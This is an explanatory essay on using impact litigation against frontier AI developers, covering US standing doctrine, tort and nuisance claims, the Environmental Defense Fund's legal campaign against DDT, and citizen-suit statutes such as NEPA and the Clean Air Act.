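# Science-backed impact litigation against frontier AI developers

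## What impact litigation is and what a plaintiff must show

Impact litigation is the use of lawsuits to change how an industry or a government behaves. The plaintiff may also want compensation, but the people behind the case chose it because a win would affect many other people. Lawyers used this method to challenge school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*. In the late 1960s, a few scientists and a lawyer founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) to fight the use of the pesticide DDT in court, relying mainly on scientific evidence.

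Since 2024 the targets of impact litigation have included frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these suits concern people whom a chatbot allegedly harmed. It is harder to sue over a developer's catastrophic-risk practices, meaning the decisions about training, testing, securing and releasing models that affect the risk of mass casualties or of humans losing control of AI. The worst of those harms have not happened, so an outsider who wants to sue over them must first satisfy general rules about who may sue and for what. The leading cases on those rules concern environmental protection, government surveillance and drug regulation.

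### What these suits can win

Impact litigation is also called strategic, test-case or public-interest litigation, and Systemic Justice's *What makes litigation strategic* lists still more names. *What is strategic litigation?*, a guide from the children's rights organisation CRIN, describes selecting the case as the first step. In practice, this distinguishes impact litigation from an ordinary damages suit, in which an injured person finds a lawyer, both want the best payment with the least delay, and a good offer ends the case. The organiser of an impact suit may be an advocacy group, a public-interest law firm, a state attorney general or a commercial law firm working for a share of the award. The organiser chooses the client, the court and the legal theory with later cases in mind.

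An impact suit can win a court order, money, documents or a settlement. An order, or injunction, makes the defendant do something or stop doing it. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas in effect ordered the abortion drug mifepristone off the American market, at the request of four medical associations and several doctors. The order did not survive the appeals, which reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Money comes as compensatory damages, which cover the plaintiff's loss, and sometimes also as punitive damages, which punish the defendant. Damages change the defendant's conduct only if paying them, or the prospect of paying them repeatedly, costs more than changing would. Documents come from discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant files. In a settlement, a company can accept terms that no judge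 would have imposed, such as outside audits, but the plaintiff can also accept money and agree to keep quiet.

That last possibility is one reason the method has critics. They call it slow, expensive, risky and elitist, and complain that it "privileges the lawyer's goals over the client's", in the summary of their case in the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Strategic Litigation Impacts* (2018). The argument for it is that a judgment legally binds a government, which can ignore a petition or a march. After hundreds of interviews across 11 countries, the Initiative concluded that such suits had improved law, policy and daily life in the areas it studied, though results varied greatly with circumstances. The Initiative is hardly neutral, since its parent foundation set it up in 2003 as an in-house public-interest law firm, according to Atlantic Philanthropies, another funder in the field.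 The cases it studied also concerned torture, schooling and land rights, so its findings may not apply to suits over software.

### From complaint to appeal

In March 2026, a young woman known publicly as Kaley won a verdict in Los Angeles against Meta and Google's YouTube. She had used social media compulsively as a small child, and the jury blamed the companies for her depression and anxiety (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Lawsuits against AI developers go through the same stages.

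A plaintiff begins a civil suit by filing a complaint. In it she names the defendants, alleges the facts and identifies a cause of action, a legal rule that entitles her to a remedy if she proves those facts. According to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026), the plaintiff, Kaley, alleged that the companies breached a duty to her by failing to warn of risks that led to addiction.

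The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss, which California courts call a demurrer, arguing that the law offers no remedy even if the facts alleged in the complaint are true. The judge assumes those facts are true and decides only the legal question. Suits built on new legal theories often end at this stage, before anyone has handed over documents or called witnesses.

If the judge doesn't dismiss the complaint, discovery follows. The plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal research, emails and test results, and can question employees under oath. Against a technology company, this may matter as much as the verdict, since journalists can't compel any of it. But judges often let a company keep the documents confidential until trial, so the public may not see them for years. After discovery, the defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial because there is nothing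 in the evidence for a jury to decide.

Jurors can't tell on their own whether an app's design caused a girl's depression, so each side hires experts to explain the science. The judge first decides whether the experts' methods are sound enough for the jury to hear their testimony. If the judge excludes the plaintiff's experts, the plaintiff usually has no case left. This risk is greater for suits that rest on science than for most others.

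Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors at Kaley's trial sided with her on every question about negligence and failure to warn. That is enough for a verdict in a California civil case. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, after a second phase, $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. A damages verdict only requires a company to pay, and $6 million is very little to Meta. The pressure comes from repeated verdicts. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the decision could influence thousands of similar suits, and two thousand awards of $6 million would total $12 billion.

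The loser can appeal, but appeal judges mostly review the law and leave the jury's factual findings alone. An appeal can also come long before any trial. A plaintiff who cannot wait for trial may ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. The mifepristone plaintiffs sued in 2022 and got theirs in 2023. An appeals court suspended part of it within days, and the U.S. Supreme Court then suspended all of it, so the drug stayed on sale throughout the Supreme Court's review. In June 2024 the Court ruled unanimously that the plaintiffs had no right to bring the case in federal court.

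### Standing in federal court

Those plaintiffs lacked standing, a personal stake in the dispute. Article III of the Constitution confines federal courts to "Cases" and "Controversies", and the Supreme Court reads those words as a limit on judges' power that leaves general complaints about policy to Congress and the President. Justice Antonin Scalia summarized the test as a question for the plaintiff: "What's it to you?" She must show that she has suffered or likely will suffer an injury in fact, that the defendant's conduct caused or will cause it, and that the order she seeks would likely remedy it. The last two conditions came later than the first, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

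In its classic statement of the injury requirement, *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an injury must be "concrete and particularized" and "actual or imminent", not conjectural or hypothetical. The burden of proof also grows as the suit proceeds. General allegations of harm may be enough to survive a motion to dismiss. At summary judgment the plaintiff needs sworn statements of specific facts, and at trial she needs evidence that stands up to challenge.

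"Particularized" means that the plaintiff must be among the injured. Being concerned or knowledgeable about the injury is not enough. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Sierra Club, a conservation group with about 78,000 members, had sued federal officials in 1969 to stop a $35 million Disney resort planned for Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. It won a preliminary injunction. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that damage to scenery and wildlife can count as an injury, but held that the Club lacked standing because it had not alleged that any of its members used the valley. Another group's brief mentioned regular Sierra Club camping trips there, but the Club had declined to rely on its members' use of the valley because it wanted to sue as a representative of the public.

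The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Sierra Club by four votes to three. It held that an "interest in a problem" was not enough, however long-standing the interest and however qualified the organisation. The majority reasoned that if the Sierra Club's concern were enough, it would have no basis for turning away any other group, "however small or short-lived", or any citizen. The ruling interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people challenge federal agencies, but later decisions applied the same idea in interpreting the Constitution. The ruling also restrained lower courts that had been more willing to let such groups sue. The phrase "an organizational interest in the problem" came from a ruling in EDF's litigation over DDT, and EDF filed a brief supporting the Sierra Club.

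Under the ruling, an organisation can still sue on behalf of members who are themselves injured, and a plaintiff who has standing may also argue the public interest. Professional expertise does not confer standing, though. The wildlife groups in *Lujan* proposed that anyone with a professional interest in a species could sue over its destruction anywhere. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this would let an elephant keeper at the Bronx Zoo sue over a project in Sri Lanka, and called the idea "beyond all reason". The Court also held, in the mifepristone case, that a group cannot create an injury by spending money on its campaign. An institute that has studied AI failures for ten years therefore does not have standing in federal court on that ground alone.

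For anyone worried about a future catastrophe, imminence is the harder requirement to meet. In *Lujan*, two members of the wildlife groups had visited habitats in Egypt and Sri Lanka that American-funded projects threatened, and they swore that they intended to return. One of them, asked when she would go, said that she did not know and that there was a civil war going on. The Court held that such "some day" intentions were too vague to show an imminent injury.

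The U.S. Supreme Court tightened the standard in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a law that widened surveillance of foreigners abroad, because they expected it to capture their own calls with foreign contacts. An appeals court found an "objectively reasonable likelihood" of that and let them sue. The Supreme Court reversed 5–4, holding that the threatened injury had to be "certainly impending". The majority listed five things that would all have to happen: the government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than another power, get a special court's approval, succeed in the interception, and capture the plaintiffs' own communications in it. A suit over the risk of an AI disaster also depends on a series of events: a developer builds a dangerous enough model, the safeguards fail, the model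 or somebody using it does great harm, and the harm reaches the plaintiff.

In the fifth footnote of *Clapper*, the majority conceded that the Court had in some cases accepted a "substantial risk" of harm. The U.S. Supreme Court again used a milder phrase in the mifepristone case, asking for an injury "likely to occur soon". The choice of words could decide an AI case, because a careful scientist might well testify to a substantial risk of catastrophe but would almost never swear that one is certainly impending. Even under the milder wording, plaintiffs may not rely on guesses about what independent people will choose to do.

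The doctors in the mifepristone case lost because they could not show causation. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, but argued that looser rules for others would send more patients with complications to their emergency rooms. The U.S. Supreme Court found this chain of causation too long, comparing it to an emergency doctor suing over a speed limit raised from 65 to 80 miles an hour. It added that standing is generally much harder to show when plaintiffs challenge how the government regulates, or doesn't regulate, someone else. All four of these cases were suits against the government. A plaintiff who sues an AI developer directly avoids that particular difficulty, because she need not predict how a company would respond to a different rule.

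She can still lose if the remedy she seeks would not redress her injury. In a part of *Lujan* that only four justices joined, Scalia observed that the American agency supplied less than 10% of the money for the Sri Lankan project, so ending that funding might not save any elephants. An order against one AI developer is open to the same objection if its rivals would go on to build the same model. The Court has also repeatedly rejected the argument that a plaintiff should have standing because nobody else could sue, on the view that some questions belong to politics. Congress cannot confer standing simply by declaring that "any person" may sue, because the Endangered Species Act used those words and the plaintiffs in *Lujan* still lost. States sometimes face a less demanding test, as Massachusetts did in the climate case *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007).

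### State courts

Article III's limits on who can sue bind only federal courts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). State courts follow their own constitutions and statutes, though some states copy the federal test closely. California's constitution has no "cases or controversies" clause, but the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets judges stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, has since 2004 required a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. A defendant can often move a state case into federal court, for instance when the parties come from different states. If the plaintiff lacks federal standing, the federal judge should normally send the case back to state court, where it can continue.

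### The claims themselves

Besides standing, a plaintiff needs a cause of action. Most suits against AI companies over injuries rely on torts, which are civil wrongs that courts have defined over centuries, or on statutes that build on tort law.

A defendant is liable for negligence if it failed to take reasonable care and so injured someone to whom it owed a duty. The injury must already have happened, because carelessness that hurts nobody is not a tort. Courts normally award money and seldom order a careless business to change how it operates.

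Under strict product liability, a company that makes or sells a defective product must pay for injuries the product causes, even if the company took all possible care. The defect may be in the design, manufacture or warnings. Here too, the plaintiff must show an injury, and the remedy is money. The thing sold must also count as a "product", and whether software does is debatable.

Failure to warn is the claim that a company knew or should have known of a danger and did not adequately warn users. Plaintiffs can bring it as a negligence or product defect claim. They must show that the lack of an adequate warning caused their injury, and if they win, they receive damages. Courts do not ordinarily order the company to add a warning, though a large award gives it good reason to do so.

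Wrongful death statutes let close relatives sue for money damages after someone's wrongful act kills a person. The relatives must still prove the underlying wrong, usually negligence or a defective product.

Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as health or safety. It suits catastrophic risk best of the five because a judge can order the defendant to stop, sometimes before the harm occurs. Public officials bring most of these suits. A private person generally must show an injury different in kind from everyone else's, which is difficult when the danger is to all of humanity. Courts also disagree over whether selling a lawful product can be a public nuisance.

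Judges have long had the power to forbid other threatened wrongs before they occur. To get such an order, the plaintiff must show that the harm is imminent and that money could not repair it, so the difficulty of proving imminence arises again. What a suit against an AI developer can achieve therefore depends on who can sue, what law they sue under, and whether the remedy can apply to the company's catastrophic-risk practices.

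## The Environmental Defense Fund's campaign against DDT, 1966 to 1973

DDT is an insecticide that the American military used against malaria and typhus in the Second World War and that farmers adopted after 1945. It was cheap, and one spraying kept killing insects for a long time. But it also stayed in soil and water and built up in the bodies of predators. EDF grew out of a lawsuit to stop the Suffolk County Mosquito Control Commission from using DDT on Long Island.

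### The Suffolk County suit

In April 1966 Carol Yannacone, with her husband Victor as her lawyer, sued Suffolk County on behalf of everyone who lived there. She asked a state court to forbid the county from spraying DDT, and sought no money. The court temporarily banned the spraying on August 15, according to *Using Courts of Equity to Protect Our Environment* (Yannacone, 1967), a speech that Victor gave to the National Audubon Society. The court based the order on the county's admission that DDT harmed wildlife. The county disputed only whether the harm was substantial or permanent.

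Other Long Island landowners had sued in 1957 to stop government planes from spraying DDT against the gypsy moth. One federal judge refused them a preliminary injunction, and another, Bruchhausen (1958), ruled against them in *Murphy v. Benson*. Yannacone thought that cross-examination would have helped them. In December 1966 he questioned James Dewey, who coordinated the pesticide programs of Cornell's agriculture college, which Yannacone counted among DDT's defenders. Dewey disclosed under oath that in 1957 he had recommended that gypsy moth programs stop using DDT. By Yannacone's account, the recommendation had sat in a Cornell filing cabinet ever since. Yannacone was not a neutral source on his own trial, but the episode shows that questioning a witness under oath could bring out evidence that ten years of public argument had not.

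The Yannacones still lost, although Judge Stanislaw (1967), in *Yannacone v. Dennison*, accepted most of their science. He found that DDT had done "extraordinary damage" to the county's natural resources and was still reducing its wildlife. But the legislature had authorized the commission to kill mosquitoes, which DDT did, and he did not think a judge could weigh whether another chemical would do so with less damage. He also rejected the nuisance claim, because the spraying did not clearly violate any established right of the plaintiff's, and told her to take the matter to the legislature.

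So good evidence of harm was not enough without a law that specified what the judge should do about it. The suit still delayed the county's use of DDT. In September 1967 Yannacone reported that the county had not used it for more than a year.

### How EDF worked

In the same speech, Yannacone urged conservationists to set up an "Environmental Defense Fund" that would go to court. EDF formed the following month. Its founders included Yannacone, the biochemist Charles Wurster, the ecologist George Woodwell and the high school biology teacher Art Cooley.

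According to Time (1969), EDF sued on behalf of all Americans and brought in scientists to testify about environmental dangers. When the Agriculture Department invited comments on DDT, EDF also wrote to scientists well beyond its own circle and urged them to respond, so that the department would not hear mainly from pesticide companies (Environmental Defense Fund, 1970). Time's *Sue the Bastards* reports that EDF accepted limited spraying of some farm poisons and did not oppose DDT in countries where malaria was a pressing danger.

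EDF won its national victory at a government agency, under an ordinary statute about pesticide labels and safety. Yannacone had been largely wrong about where EDF should bring its cases. He wanted to ask judges for injunctions on constitutional grounds because he distrusted agencies, which he called their own judge, jury and executioner, and thought them incapable of deciding ecological questions.

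### The evidence from birds

Wurster began studying DDT in 1963, when he was a researcher at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire. The town sprayed its elms with DDT that year to protect them from Dutch elm disease. He, Doris Wurster and Walter Strickland collected dead birds in Hanover and in Norwich, Vermont, a town across the river that did not spray. They found 151 in Hanover and 10 in Norwich, and estimated that Hanover had lost about 70% of its robins. Chemical analysis of the dead birds' organs suggested that DDT had killed them.

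Woodwell, Wurster and Peter Isaacson then measured DDT residues in a Long Island salt marsh. In a 1967 paper, they reported 0.04 parts per million in plankton and 75 in a ring-billed gull. This nearly two-thousandfold increase up the food chain answered the objection that the amounts in the environment were too small to matter.

The most important evidence concerned eggshells. In 1967 the British biologist Derek Ratcliffe compared eggs from old and new collections and found that the shells of peregrine falcons and sparrowhawks had become lighter soon after the Second World War, just when DDT came into use. Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson found the same pattern in American collections a year later. In three species of birds of prey whose numbers had collapsed, shells had thinned by 19% or more, beginning in 1947. They also gathered herring gull eggs from five states and found that those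 with more DDT residue had thinner shells.

Feeding experiments mattered because something else that arrived in the late 1940s could still have caused the thinning. Robert Heath and colleagues, at a federal wildlife laboratory, gave mallards food containing DDE, the main substance that DDT breaks down into. The ducks laid eggs with thinner shells, and more of the eggs cracked. A skeptic who objected that the doses in such experiments were unnaturally large still had to explain why wild birds with high residues showed the same damage.

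### Rehearsal in Wisconsin

Wisconsin law let citizens ask a state agency for a formal ruling on what a statute covered. Conservation groups there asked whether DDT was a water pollutant, and EDF went to Madison to argue that it was. The hearing ran from December 1968 to May 1969. Wurster and Hickey testified, and Yannacone cross-examined the other side's witnesses.

DDT's defenders usually stressed its good safety record in people, which did little to answer evidence of harm to hawks and gulls. Under cross-examination, Harry Hays, who ran the federal Agriculture Department's pesticide registration office, conceded that the office relied on manufacturers for its safety data. In 1970 the hearing examiner ruled that DDT polluted Wisconsin's waters. The state became one of eight that outlawed DDT except in emergencies, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Regulatory History*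 (1975).

### Forcing the government to act

The federal campaign used the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), which barred companies from selling a pesticide unless the Agriculture Department had registered it as meeting the statute's safety standards. The department could begin to withdraw a registration by sending the company a notice of cancellation. The company could then demand a scientific advisory committee and a public hearing, and could keep selling until the process ended. To stop sales sooner, the Secretary of Agriculture had to suspend the registration, which required an "imminent hazard to the public".

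On October 31, 1969, EDF, the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society and a Michigan group petitioned the Secretary of Agriculture to issue cancellation notices for every DDT product and to suspend their registrations. They attached a large file of scientific studies. The Secretary issued notices for four uses (on shade trees, on tobacco, around the home and in water), asked for comments on the others, and did not respond to the request for suspension. *Toward a Noisier Spring* (1974), in Environmental Law Reporter, called all four uses insignificant.

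Courts review an agency's decisions, and the Secretary could say that he had not made one. But in May 1970 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Hardin* that his inaction was ripe for review and that he had a duty to grant or deny the request. It also held that EDF had standing, reasoning that the law protects people who take in pesticide residues, however unwillingly, and that a group with an organizational interest in the problem could represent them. Two years later, the Supreme Court held in *Sierra Club v. Morton* that an interest in a problem was not enough to give a group standing (see the previous section).

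The Secretary was told to decide and give reasons, and he again refused to suspend DDT. He acknowledged that large doses had caused cancer in test animals and that DDT was toxic to certain birds, bees and fish. But he thought it was important for disease control and some crops, and he proposed to keep studying which uses were essential.

EDF went back to court, and in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus*, Chief Judge Bazelon (1971) ruled that the Secretary had to issue cancellation notices for DDT. He reasoned that Congress had amended FIFRA in 1964 so that any "substantial question of safety" would trigger those notices and leave the manufacturer to prove its product safe. By saying that DDT's safety needed more study, the Secretary had found a substantial question, and the study had to take place within the statutory process, which included a public hearing. Bazelon added that the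 benefits of DDT might justify keeping it on the market after that hearing, but they could not justify refusing to start the process.

This ruling was the turning point of the campaign. EDF won it without proving to any federal judge that DDT was too dangerous to sell. It only had to show that the government itself had serious doubts. Judge Roger Robb dissented, complaining that the court was "undertaking to manage the Department of Agriculture" without any hearing to test EDF's fears.

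EDF got less on suspension. Bazelon deferred to the Secretary's estimate of how likely harm was, but ordered him to explain what counted as an imminent hazard. Bazelon also approved the department's existing view that a hazard may be imminent even if its effects will not appear for many years. That is far more generous than the imminence test federal courts now apply to standing.

By then the newly created EPA, under Administrator William Ruckelshaus, had taken over pesticide regulation. On January 15, 1971, eight days after the ruling, EPA issued cancellation notices for all remaining DDT products. Ruckelshaus refused to suspend sales in the meantime, and refused again after the court told him to reconsider. A scientific panel had by then reported that DDT was not an imminent hazard to human health but did harm the environment, and that its use should end as soon as possible. EDF never won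 an emergency halt at the federal level, so DDT stayed on the market throughout the proceedings.

### Two conclusions from one record

The federal hearing began in August 1971 at the request of 31 companies that formulated DDT products, and it lasted seven months. EPA counted 125 expert witnesses and 9,312 pages of transcript. EPA's staff and EDF argued against DDT, while the companies and the Agriculture Department defended it.

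Edmund Sweeney, the hearing examiner, recommended in April 1972 that almost all the registrations continue. On June 14 Ruckelshaus overruled him and cancelled nearly all of them, effective at the end of the year. DDT's defenders have accused Ruckelshaus ever since of ignoring his own judge. *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (Easter, 2020), a blog post by a critic of those defenders, compares Sweeney's recommendation with Ruckelshaus's decision and concludes that Ruckelshaus disagreed with Sweeney rather than ignoring him.

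Sweeney found that DDT could hurt fish when applied directly to water, that it could harm beneficial animals, and that it concentrated in organisms and passed through food chains. But he was not convinced that it endangered people, and he thought its usefulness outweighed the harm the witnesses had shown.

Ruckelshaus differed most clearly over how to combine the evidence on birds. The companies attacked each piece separately, arguing that the laboratory birds had eaten exaggerated doses under stress, that cross-examination had exposed inconsistencies in Heath's testimony, and that the statistical link between residues and shells in the wild was weak. Ruckelshaus replied that the laboratory data did not have to prove the point alone. He reasoned that the data, the observations from the wild, and a hypothesis that might explain both together made it more likely than not that DDE thinned eggshells.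 Later research supported him. Easter notes that by 1975 an EPA review cited 179 studies on eggshell thinning alone.

American farmers used most of their DDT on cotton. Sweeney noted that this use was falling and thought it should fall further as replacements improved, but he saw no case yet for a ban. Ruckelshaus thought adequate substitutes already existed. He conceded that they could be more poisonous in the short run, and EPA and the Agriculture Department used the six months before the ban took effect to train people to handle them safely. Ruckelshaus kept DDT available for public health and quarantine, allowed exports, and made temporary exceptions for a few minor crops. EPA cancelled the last farm registrations in April 1973, according to Environmental Law Reporter.

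Both sides appealed, the companies because they thought the order went too far and EDF because the order left some uses in place. Judge Wilkey rejected both appeals in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* in December 1973. He considered only whether "substantial evidence" in the record supported the order, and he wrote that the same record might also have supported the opposite decision. He gave Sweeney's view limited weight because the case did not depend on how witnesses behaved on the stand, and because Sweeney, a specialist in coal mine accidents, had no relevant expertise.

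This deference helped EDF, but if Ruckelshaus had agreed with Sweeney, the same test would probably have protected a decision to keep DDT on sale. EDF could make the government hold a hearing and could fill the record with scientific evidence, but it could not make the Administrator agree.

### Where the usual description goes wrong

The DDT campaign began more than three years before NEPA, the law on environmental impact statements, took effect in 1970, and EDF's federal case relied on a pesticide statute from 1947. The campaign is often described as scientists suing polluters under environmental law, but most of that description is wrong. The pesticide companies invoked NEPA in the 1973 appeal, arguing that EPA should have prepared an impact statement before banning DDT. Wilkey held that the hearing had served the same purpose.

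The defendants were mostly public bodies, namely a county, two federal departments and then EPA. Companies that appeared had usually joined a case to defend their product. Montrose Chemical, the last American manufacturer of DDT, joined the 1971 case on the government's side.

EDF sued Montrose directly in 1970 over the DDT waste its Los Angeles plant was putting into the sewers. According to the Justice Department, the plant released an estimated 1,800 tons of DDT from 1947 until the discharges stopped in 1971. The suit's outcome is poorly documented, and it is unclear whether EDF's action stopped the discharges. The suit did not settle Montrose's responsibility for the damage, since the federal and California governments sued over that in 1990. The suit against Montrose thus contributed much less to the national ban than the suits against regulators.

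Finally, DDT was already causing harm. Scientists could count dead robins and measure eggshells, and the damage continued with each season's spraying. One of Ruckelshaus's reasons was the more speculative claim that DDT might cause cancer in people, but he also had a large body of evidence about injuries that had already happened.

### Was it the lawsuits?

American use of DDT was falling long before the ban. It peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959 and had dropped to just under 12 million by the early 1970s, a fall of 85%. EPA attributes the decline to insects' growing resistance, better pesticides, public concern and government restrictions, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Use peaked three years before Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), the book that made pesticides a public controversy, and eight years before EDF existed, so neither can have started the decline.

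EPA credits Carson's book with stirring widespread public concern, and between 1963 and 1969 four official committees recommended phasing DDT out. The Agriculture Department had also cut its own spraying of DDT from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to just over 100,000 in 1967. But none of this ended the use of DDT on cotton, which accounted for over 80% of remaining use. In 1970 the department cancelled DDT's registration for 50 food crops, but not for cotton.

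Historians differ in emphasis. Thomas Dunlap's *DDT: Scientists, Citizens, and Public Policy* (1981) gives scientists and the hearings a central role. Elena Conis, in *How to Sell a Poison* (2022), pays more attention to commercial interests.

The lawsuits are the best explanation for why the remaining DDT use ended when it did, though they probably did not cause most of the earlier decline. EPA sent the decisive notices because a court had ordered it to. The creation of EPA also mattered, because the Agriculture Department was still defending DDT at the hearing and would hardly have banned it a few months later. According to Environmental Law Reporter, one environmentalist at the time called the DDT case the first in which a citizens' group had permanently stopped a damaging activity nationwide and had an appeals court uphold the result.

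Ending DDT use also cost little. Easter cites later EPA estimates of $7.75 million in added costs for cotton producers nationally and 2.2 cents a year for each consumer. A ban on a profitable, growing product with no substitute would have been much harder to win.

The campaign relied on these conditions:

- The harm was already happening, and scientists could measure it. In Suffolk County even the defendant admitted some of it.
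- Outsiders could collect the evidence. Nobody needed Montrose's permission to weigh an eggshell or test a dead gull.
- Scientists were willing to testify and to face cross-examination, and EDF had lawyers who knew how to question the experts on the other side.
- A statute already required government approval to sell the product. A substantial question about safety was enough to reopen that approval, and the manufacturer then had to prove its case.
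- FIFRA let any person whom an order would adversely affect go to court, and judges in 1970 read such permissions generously.
- A regulator had the power to end most uses nationwide. Courts could order it to start the process, and its head turned out to be willing to finish it.
- Farmers had workable substitutes and were already using much less DDT.
- *Silent Spring* and several official reports had made restrictions respectable before EDF asked for them.

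## Statutes that let outsiders sue: NEPA and today's AI safety laws

EDF used a pesticide statute to sue over DDT, and the environmental statutes Congress passed in the 1970s gave outsiders many more ways to sue. The best known of these statutes is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws about catastrophic risks from AI, but those laws leave enforcement almost entirely to governments.

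### How a NEPA suit works

NEPA applies to "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The action can be something the government does itself, such as building a dam, or a permit, licence or grant that a private project needs. Before going ahead, the agency must write an environmental impact statement that describes the likely effects and the alternatives. It may begin with a shorter environmental assessment and stop there if it finds no significant effects. Agencies also exempt categories of routine action from both documents.

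NEPA itself doesn't let a project's opponents sue, so they use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people whom an agency has harmed ask a federal court to set aside a decision that is arbitrary or breaks the law. They sue the agency, and the company seeking the permit usually joins the case on the agency's side. A typical plaintiff lives near the site and argues that the agency wrote no impact statement or left something important out of it. The judge normally reviews the agency's own file and hears no witnesses. If the plaintiff wins, the judge can cancel the approval, send the agency back to study the matter further, and sometimes halt work in the meantime. The agency can then approve the same project again, because the Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

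*Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) gave NEPA its force. The Commission, which licensed nuclear plants, had written its own rules for complying with the statute. Under those rules, its staff would prepare an environmental statement, but the board that ran the licensing hearing could ignore it unless somebody raised an environmental objection. The Commission had approved construction of some plants before NEPA took effect, including Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. It would not consider environmental harm from those plants until their owners applied for operating licences, when construction would be nearly finished.

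Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit wrote that this "crabbed interpretation" made "a mockery of the Act". He held that the Commission had to weigh environmental costs at every important stage, even if no one objected, and told it to consider pausing construction while it did so. But he wrote that a court probably could not overturn the Commission's final choice unless the balance it struck was arbitrary or plainly gave the environment too little weight. The Commission rewrote its rules, and licensing slowed across the industry. Calvert Cliffs began commercial operation in 1975 and is still running.

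Opponents of a project may be content with delay, because a developer paying interest on borrowed money may change the design or give up. The Supreme Court made delay harder to win in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The federal Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, after an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval, partly because the Board had not fully analyzed the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

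The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on how much detail to include in an environmental impact statement and how far to trace a project's indirect effects, and that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that it doesn't regulate. He added that a flawed statement does not justify cancelling an approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better one. Three justices agreed only with the outcome, on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject a railway because of what others did with the oil.

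NEPA does not apply to frontier AI development, because no federal agency has to approve the training or release of a model. Even under a licensing system, NEPA might not require regulators to study the public's fear of AI. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), residents near Three Mile Island, where a reactor partially melted down in 1979, wanted regulators to study the psychological harm of restarting the plant's undamaged reactor. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them, holding that NEPA covers the effects of changes in the physical environment and that a risk is "by definition, unrealized in the physical world". Regulators may still have to study what an accident would do to land, water and people, so a licensing system for AI could bring some catastrophic risks under NEPA.

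### Suing the polluter directly

The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972 contain citizen-suit clauses, which let private people sue a company for breaking a pollution limit or operating without a required permit. The plaintiff must first give the company, the state and EPA 60 days' notice. She can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court. If she wins, the judge can order the company to comply, pay penalties to the Treasury and pay her legal fees.

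A plaintiff suing under these clauses has to prove that the company exceeded its pollution limit. She does not have to win the hardest scientific argument, over whether the limit was sensible or the pollution made anyone ill.

She still needs standing, but a legal limit makes that easier to show. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a South Carolina wastewater plant had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995. The trial judge found no proven harm to the river, but the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that environmental groups could sue because their members had stopped swimming and fishing there out of reasonable concern about the discharges. When the Court rejected the surveillance plaintiffs' fears 13 years later in *Clapper*, it distinguished *Laidlaw* because nobody in that case had disputed that the unlawful discharges were happening. A person who fears an AI developer's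 practices has no comparable limit to cite.

### Why Massachusetts could sue over climate change

Congress can also ease the standing test by giving people a procedural right, such as the right to have an agency study a project before approving it. The Supreme Court explained this in a footnote to *Lujan*, using the example of someone who lives beside the site of a proposed dam and sues because the agency skipped the impact statement. She can't prove that the statement would have changed the agency's decision, and the dam may be years from completion. Requiring her to prove that the decision would have changed, or that the harm is imminent, would make the procedure almost impossible to enforce. She therefore doesn't have to meet the usual standards for redressability and immediacy, but she still needs a concrete interest, such as a home that the dam would flood.

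In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Massachusetts could sue EPA for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act gave people a right to challenge such refusals. The Court held that plaintiffs with a procedural right need only show "some possibility" that a win would lead the agency to reconsider the decision that harmed them. Massachusetts had a concrete interest because the rising sea was already taking coastal land it owned. The majority added that states deserve "special solicitude" because they give up powers such as negotiating treaties when they join the union.

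EPA objected that American cars were a small part of a global problem. The Court replied that American transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and that an order that only slowed an injury could still redress it. A plaintiff could use that reasoning against the argument that stopping one AI developer is useless while its rivals continue, though her case would be weaker if the rivals would take over the work.

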